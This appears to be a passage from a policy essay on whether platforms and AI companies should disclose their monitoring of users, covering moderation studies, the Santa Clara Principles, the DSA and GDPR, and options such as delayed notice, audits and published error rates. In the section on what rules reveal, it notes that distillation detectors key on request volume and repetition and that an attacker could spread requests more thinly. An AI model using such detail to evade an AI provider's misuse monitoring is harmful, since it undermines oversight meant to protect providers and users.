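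In a companion study, *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019) surveyed 907 users a few hours after they had a post removed. Of these users, 37% did not understand why it was removed, and 29% expressed some frustration. Those who had read the community's rules or received an explanation were more likely to think the removal was fair and to say they would post again. People who answer such a survey may be angrier, or more attached to the site, than those who ignore it.

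A third study, *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023), followed 5.9 million users of two large Reddit communities over 13 months. It compared people who had seen moderators explain a removal to somebody else with similar people who hadn't. The witnesses went on to post more, so public enforcement doesn't always frighten users who follow the rules. They learned from the explanations what the rules were and that most of what they wanted to write was allowed.

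These findings are all averages. *Who, Why, and How*, based on 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit between 2021 and 2025, criticises earlier research for treating moderation as uniform, when its effect may depend on who acts, what the violation was and the wording of the message. A curt notice from an unnamed system may do less good than the best explanations in the older data.

### How much to explain

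In *How Much Information?* (2016), René Kizilcec varied how much explanation students got about their grades in an online course where they graded each other's essays. An algorithm adjusted the marks because some students grade harshly and others generously. One group saw only their final grade. A second group also read a short explanation of why and how the algorithm had adjusted it. A third group got the explanation along with the original marks and the adjustments.

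Kizilcec found that the amount of explanation did not affect trust among students who got the grade they expected. Students who got a lower grade trusted the system less, unless they received a short explanation. Showing them the original marks as well eroded the trust that the short explanation had restored, probably because a student could then see that a classmate had given her a higher mark than her final grade.

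According to WARC, a marketing site, the experiment had 103 students. That is about 34 at each level, and if half were disappointed, only about 17 at each level could show the effect. The pattern is plausible, but a result from groups that small can easily change when somebody repeats the experiment.

Fraud teams could still find Kizilcec's result somewhat reassuring. Customers may value a short reason ("we held this transfer because the login looked unlike your usual ones") more than a list of signals, and a short reason reveals much less to a thief. But Kizilcec measured trust, and people can trust a company that doesn't deserve it. The students who saw all the numbers may have trusted the system less because they were better able to judge it. A bank that explains just enough to keep customers content, but too little for them to spot a mistake, would do well in this experiment and still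 fall short of Tyler's idea of a fair process.

### Which studies compare secret with open monitoring

Only the Wikipedia study compares monitoring that was secret with the same monitoring in the open.

| What the researchers measured | What they compared | Does it test secrecy against openness? |
|---|---|---|
| Views of Wikipedia articles | The same surveillance before and after the press exposed it | Yes, but through a scandal, not an announcement |
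| Willingness to speak on Facebook | People with and without a reminder of surveillance | Partly, since most had probably heard of it |
| Stress and performance at work | Monitoring and no monitoring | No |
| Attitudes at work | More open and less open monitoring | Partly, since "less open" is rarely secret |
| Later removals on Reddit | Removals with and without an explanation | No, only whether moderators gave a reason |
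| Trust in a grade | Three amounts of explanation | No, everyone knew about the grading |

The correlation of 0.19 between workplace monitoring and stress describes monitoring that workers knew about or suspected, because a worker who has no idea that her employer is watching can't be stressed by it. It therefore doesn't measure the harm of covert monitoring. If anything, it reflects some of the stress caused by telling people they are monitored.

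### When telling people does harm

Disclosing monitoring can deter lawful users, which is a difficulty for anyone who favours disclosure. Before June 2013, Wikipedia's readers looked up terrorism without worrying about the NSA. If the agency had calmly announced its programme, some of them would probably have stopped earlier. A company that hides its monitoring can argue that it spares its lawful users the same discomfort.

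The argument for secrecy works only while the secret lasts. Suppose a notice would deter users from 5% of their lawful activity, and a scandal would deter them from 10%. Over ten years, the company does less harm by keeping quiet only if the secret lasts more than five years. By this reckoning, the marker in Claude Code was a bad choice, because developers exposed it after 89 days and the reception was angry. LinkedIn's scan for extensions looks better, because few people noticed it for nearly nine years.

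That comparison also shows a flaw in this way of judging monitoring, which favors companies that hide it well. Wikipedia's readers were under the same surveillance in May 2013 as in July. Secrecy spared them worry but left any risk in place, and it kept them from deciding whether to accept that risk. Some people have good reason to hold back once they know the facts. A woman who learns that a chatbot's maker may send the police to her home might prefer to write in a paper notebook, and she is better off knowing about that possibility.

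The chilling effect may also depend on the kind of disclosure. Readers learned from Snowden's documents that someone might be watching, but not what would count against them. Fable 5's hidden limits left the same uncertainty and made some safety researchers wary of using the model. On Reddit, people who saw specific explanations posted more. All three cases are consistent with vague notices frightening lawful users and precise ones reassuring them, but encyclopedia readers, machine learning researchers and Reddit posters differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove it.

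An AI company could test this directly by randomly assigning new users to see its usual privacy policy, a plain notice that software checks chats and staff may read some of them, or the same notice with a list of what gets people reported. It would count how many people in each group ask lawful but sensitive questions, such as ones about depression or a sexually transmitted disease. If 10% normally ask such questions, the company would need about 13,500 users in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall to 9%. A company with a popular chatbot could recruit that many quickly.

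A system like Anthropic's Clio could do the counting without exposing anyone. OpenAI has also promised to show a warning to people who use ChatGPT without logging in. It could compare what they ask about before and after the warning appears, as Penney did with Wikipedia, and publish the difference.

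## Rules on notice, reasons and appeal

A company can test which notices deter lawful users, but it can't always choose whether to give notice. Voluntary standards and European law already call for companies to disclose certain things to the public, the affected user or an outside checker. These rules were written mostly with social networks in mind, so applying them to a bot score or a flagged prompt takes some argument.

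### The Santa Clara Principles

In May 2018 a coalition of campaign groups and academics published a short standard for companies that remove users' posts or suspend their accounts. According to the Benton Institute's *The Santa Clara Principles on Transparency and Accountability in Content Moderation*, a company should publish the number of posts it removes and accounts it suspends. It should also tell all users what it prohibits, tell each affected user why it acted, and let users appeal.

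The coalition later revised the standard, partly because companies had begun to show some posts to fewer people instead of removing them. The revised version allows a company to skip the notice for such things as spam, phishing and malware, as long as it lists these exceptions in its published rules. Anyone can then find out which cases are exempt. This applies Dennis Thompson's idea of second-order publicity to a website.

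Apple, Google, LinkedIn and Reddit are among the companies that endorsed the original Santa Clara Principles, but the coalition behind the principles found that very few companies had fully met them. Some services suspended appeals during the COVID-19 pandemic, when many were relying more on automated moderation and users probably needed appeals most. LinkedIn could scan members' browsers without breaking its commitment to the principles, because they apply when a company acts against a post or an account, and the scan only collected information.

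### The EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) made much of this compulsory in the EU, and has applied in full since February 2024. A company's duties depend on the kind of service it runs. A hosting service stores information that users provide and ask it to store, as a web host does. An online platform is a hosting service that also makes the information public, as a social network does. The main duties, taken from the Council of the European Union's text of the act, are these:

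| Duty | Who has it | When the company may stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| Publish its rules and how it enforces them, including by software | All services the act covers | No stated exception |
| Report every year on enforcement, including the error rates of its software | All except small companies | Small companies needn't report |
| Give a user reasons for removing or hiding her post, or suspending her account | Hosting services | It has no contact details, the post is deceptive bulk advertising, or an authority ordered the removal |
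| Tell the police about suspected threats to life or safety | Hosting services | It need not tell the user |
| Hear complaints for six months and cooperate with outside dispute bodies | Online platforms, except small companies | Small companies needn't do either |

The company must give the user its reasons by the day the restriction starts. These include the facts it relied on, the rule the user broke, whether software was involved, and how to challenge the decision. A social network therefore can't make a post harder to find for breaking its rules without telling the user, as it could if it only had to report removals.

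The act contains no exception for a company's own investigations, so a company that suspends a suspected fraudster has to tell him why at once. But the duty begins only when the company restricts his account, so it can flag a suspect and watch him without telling him for as long as it leaves the account alone. This gives investigators the time they need, though someone the software wrongly flags could be watched for months.

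Public authorities have more room than companies to delay notice and withhold reasons. When a court or agency orders a company to remove a post or hand over a user's data, it can also set when the company tells the user. If it is asking for data, it can withhold its reasons from the company to protect a criminal investigation. In these cases someone outside the company has decided that secrecy is necessary, whereas a company's fraud team usually makes that decision itself.

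The duty to contact the police has a lower threshold than the AI companies' own rules. A hosting service must report a suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety if the crime is "likely to take place", even if the danger is not imminent. It must also provide all the relevant information it has. In San Francisco, Anthropic reported a user but refused to show the police his messages.

Figures in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) suggest that large platforms can explain themselves to everyone, though companies may object that they can't. By February 2026, users had contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms had overturned about 30% of them. Anthropic reversed only 3.3% of the bans that users appealed, but the two rates aren't comparable because hiding a post differs from banning an account.

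### How far the act reaches chatbots and APIs

On 31 August 2026 the EU classed ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine", according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The category covers search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search feature has about 185.6 million, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. By January 2027 OpenAI must assess the risks its service creates, and it will face independent audits and requests for data from approved researchers.

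ChatGPT's designation under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) does little directly for a user whose account OpenAI suspends. The Act's duty to give reasons applies to hosting services, and lawyers disagree about whether a search engine is one. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search feature and leaves the status of ordinary chat open.

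In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue that ChatGPT is a hosting service in any case, because users provide the prompts and implicitly ask OpenAI to store them by using a chat that remembers earlier messages. The argument is stronger for custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up and can share. Anyone with an account can find the public ones, so they may make ChatGPT an online platform too.

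The legal scholar Philipp Hacker and his colleagues disagree, arguing that chatbot users request information but hardly provide any, because the model writes the text. That is a good reason not to treat the answers as hosted content, but it is less convincing for the prompts, which users write and can lose their accounts over.

OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT, its search feature, custom GPTs, a developer forum and the video generator Sora 1, but does not list the API. It also mentions the complaint system that the act requires of platforms.

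The argument that storing prompts makes a provider a host doesn't work well for an API. A developer's program often sends the whole conversation with each request, so the provider doesn't need to store it. A provider that keeps the text for 30 days to look for misuse does so for its own purposes, not because the customer asked. The API looks more like hosting if customers use it to store files or past conversations. Even then, the provider would seldom make anything public, so customers would be entitled to reasons but not to a complaint system or an outside dispute body.

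### What the GDPR adds

The GDPR covers almost any company that handles the personal data of people in the EU. A company that collects data from people must tell them what it will use the data for, who else will receive it and how long it will keep it. This is separate from the duty to ask for consent before reading data from a device, which was the issue with reCAPTCHA.

A company that got personal data from somebody else doesn't have to tell people if doing so would seriously impair the purpose of using it. That exception would suit covert monitors, but it doesn't cover data that comes from the people themselves. In a 2025 case about ticket inspectors' body cameras in Stockholm, the EU's highest court held that a person being observed is the source of the data, so the company has to inform that person directly. By the same reasoning, a site that records typing has to tell its visitors.

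EU countries can pass their own exceptions to protect criminal investigations. The UK, which kept the regulation after Brexit, lets private companies withhold information to the extent that providing it would be likely to prejudice the prevention or detection of crime.

The duties are stricter when software alone makes a decision that seriously affects someone. The company must disclose that it makes decisions this way and give "meaningful information about the logic involved". The person can ask for a human to review the decision and can contest it. These duties don't apply if an employee makes the decision, but the employee must do more than approve what the software decided. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court found that staff had played little more than a symbolic part when Uber blocked drivers it suspected of fraud, and it ordered the company to explain the decisions.

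Another case, in 2025, clarified how much a company has to explain. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The EU's highest court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the software had used the data, but not to the algorithm itself. If the credit agency thought that even an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it had to show the secret to a regulator or a court, which would decide what the customer could see.

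### What AI companies publish

AI companies are fairly open about the fact that they monitor users and about the general rules, as Anthropic was about its 30-day rule. OpenAI disclosed in an EU report for 2024 that human investigators search for fraud on their own initiative, which might surprise users who assume the monitoring is automatic.

The companies also publish totals, but some are hard to use. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports that from January to June 2026 governments made 146 requests for the content of users' data, 620 for other data and 28 in emergencies. These numbers don't include the people OpenAI reported to the police on its own initiative. In its EU report for 2025, OpenAI counted warnings as suspensions of service, so that total would overstate how many people lost access.

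In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, announced an agreement for companies to share information with each other about threats and weaknesses. A company that wrongly linked a customer to an attack could in principle pass that suspicion to its competitors without the customer knowing.

Of the 2026 proposals, Canada's Bill C-34 deals with chatbots most directly. Judging by the government's summary, the public would learn more under the bill than a user whom a company reported by mistake would.

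### One flagged developer

Suppose a self-employed developer in Lyon checks small shops' websites for security holes and uses an AI model through an API to write the tests. Her requests look a lot like an attacker's. On Monday the provider's software flags them, on Wednesday an employee reads some of them, and on Friday the employee suspends her account.

| Rules | Monday to Thursday | Friday | Afterwards |
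|---|---|---|---|
| Santa Clara Principles, if the provider follows them | Nothing | The provider tells her the reason | She can appeal to the provider |
| DSA, if the API counts as hosting | Nothing | The provider gives her a full statement of reasons | She can go to court |
| DSA, if it doesn't | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| GDPR | Only the general notice she got when she signed up | Probably nothing more, since an employee decided | She can ask for her data, normally within a month, and complain to the French regulator |

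The developer would therefore learn on Friday that something was wrong, if only because her service had stopped working. Whether she also got an explanation would depend on the legal status of APIs, which is unsettled. The provider might choose to warn her sooner. For example, developers using Claude Fable 5 through the API get a refusal and a reason when a filter blocks a request, but not when software finds a pattern across many requests.

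Who sold her the access also matters. If she used Claude through Amazon's Bedrock, Amazon's staff would review the flagged text, so the explanation would presumably have to come from Amazon. If she used a reseller, the provider would know only the reseller's account, and she might hear nothing. If she had 20 employees and the account belonged to her company, the GDPR would help less because it protects people, not companies.

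### What each rule would reveal to an abuser

The usual objection to these rules is that they help abusers. A company can hide four things, and we can test the objection by asking which of them each rule would expose.

| | Existence of monitoring | Rule | Action against a user | Signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santa Clara Principles | In general terms | Yes | Yes, except for listed cases such as spam | No |
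| DSA | Yes | Yes | Yes, once the company restricts the user | No |
| GDPR | Yes | The purpose, and the logic of fully automated decisions | Partly | The main factors, if software alone decided |

None of these rules requires a company to publish its list of signals. Telling users about an action does help abusers somewhat, but often no more than the action itself does. If an attacker runs 50 accounts one way and 50 another, and the first 50 stop working, he knows which method failed whether or not he gets a notice. The notice mainly helps the innocent user, who has only one account and nothing to compare it with.

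The objection is stronger for hidden restrictions. An attacker may not notice that a site is showing his posts to nobody, and a notice would prompt him to open a new account. The EU decided that ordinary users' interest in knowing outweighs the advantage of secrecy, except against bulk advertising. That seems right for a social network, where a user may rely on being heard, but a bank that delays a suspicious payment for an hour has a better case for not telling the customer until the hour is over.

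Of these rules, the GDPR comes closest to making providers reveal the signals they use to detect misuse. A provider that had to explain why its software cut off a customer might have to mention the volume and repetitiveness of her requests, and a distiller could use that to spread his requests more thinly. But Anthropic has already published volume and repetition as signs of distillation. The exact thresholds would help him much more, and a company can explain a decision in plain words without revealing them.

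### Options between disclosure and silence

American police who tap a suspect's phone must normally tell him within 90 days of the tap ending, though a judge can postpone this. Delayed notice keeps the investigation secret while secrecy matters, and still lets the suspect challenge what the police did. If they were wrong about him, the delay harms him because he can't correct them in the meantime.

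Delayed notice also tends to become permanent if nobody sets a limit. When Microsoft sued the US government in 2016, it said courts had issued about 2,600 orders in 18 months forbidding it to tell customers about demands for their data. About two-thirds of those orders had no end date. The government later restricted such orders, and Microsoft dropped the case.

An AI company could promise to tell users within 90 days that a person had read their chats, unless an outside authority asked it to wait. Anthropic says Alibaba's distillation campaign lasted about six weeks, so a notice sent at 90 days would have come too late to help the attackers. The delay would need to be longer against a patient attacker.

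A company can show its secret signals to an outside auditor who publishes only a verdict. For example, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children keeps a list of digital fingerprints of known abuse images, which companies use to detect copies. The images can't be made public, so in 2023 the center had Concentrix check the list. Concentrix reviewed more than 538,000 images and videos and confirmed that 99.99% belonged on it. The audit was unusually burdensome because people had to look at the material.

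The DSA requires the largest services to be audited every year at their own expense. The services may remove details from the published reports if publishing those details would make them less secure. A California law on AI safety frameworks usefully requires a developer that blacks out part of its framework to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can.

An audit of a whole system won't help someone who lost her account by mistake. She needs an outside reviewer who can see the evidence in her case, and companies don't always provide it. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the DSA's independent dispute bodies, had received more than 14,000 requests to review suspended accounts by March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). More than 5,000 fell within its remit, but platforms sent enough material for it to decide fewer than 150. It overturned the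 suspension in 35% of those cases, though the cases that platforms chose to document may not be typical.

In the other cases the platforms said they couldn't find the content, or sent something of little use, such as the text of the user's profile. The centre then normally decides for the user by default, but its decisions aren't binding, so a user can win without getting her account back. The process can work when the centre sees the evidence. After TikTok suspended a Romanian user for hate speech, the centre found that the post degraded nobody, and TikTok accepted the decision.

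AI companies would also have to keep the whole exchange while an appeal was possible. The centre takes 65 days on average to decide, while Anthropic normally deletes unflagged text after 30, so a reviewer might otherwise see the alarming message but not the harmless conversation around it. Users would have to accept this longer storage to get a fair hearing.

A secret experiment is easier to defend if it must end on a fixed date unless somebody renews it. The American law behind the NSA's bulk collection of phone records had an end date, and Congress renewed it several times while the public didn't know how the agency was using it. When the law expired in June 2015, after Snowden's disclosures, Congress voted to end the bulk collection. The lapse did little harm to security because it lasted only a day or two. But the end date had little effect until members of Congress and their voters knew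 how the NSA was using the law.

AI companies have used end dates mainly for exemptions from monitoring. Anthropic offers eligible customers zero retention with its strongest models for "a limited time", but its list of models under the 30-day rule gives only the date each was added. An expiry date in the software would have helped end the use of the marker in Claude Code, which Anthropic left running after it had stronger protections. Resellers who took the program apart could have read the date and waited for it to pass, but they could already have read the marker.

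**Published error rates.** The DSA requires services to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated tools. Publishing these figures barely weakens security. It does more commercial harm, because a company that counts its mistakes honestly will look worse than a rival that tests its detector on a sample full of obvious abusers.

Every company could check a random sample of its flags and publish the share that were wrong, which would make the companies' figures comparable. The same check would show how many of Anthropic's bans are mistaken. The share of wrong flags can be high for rare offences even with a good detector, so a company should publish it alongside what happens after a flag.
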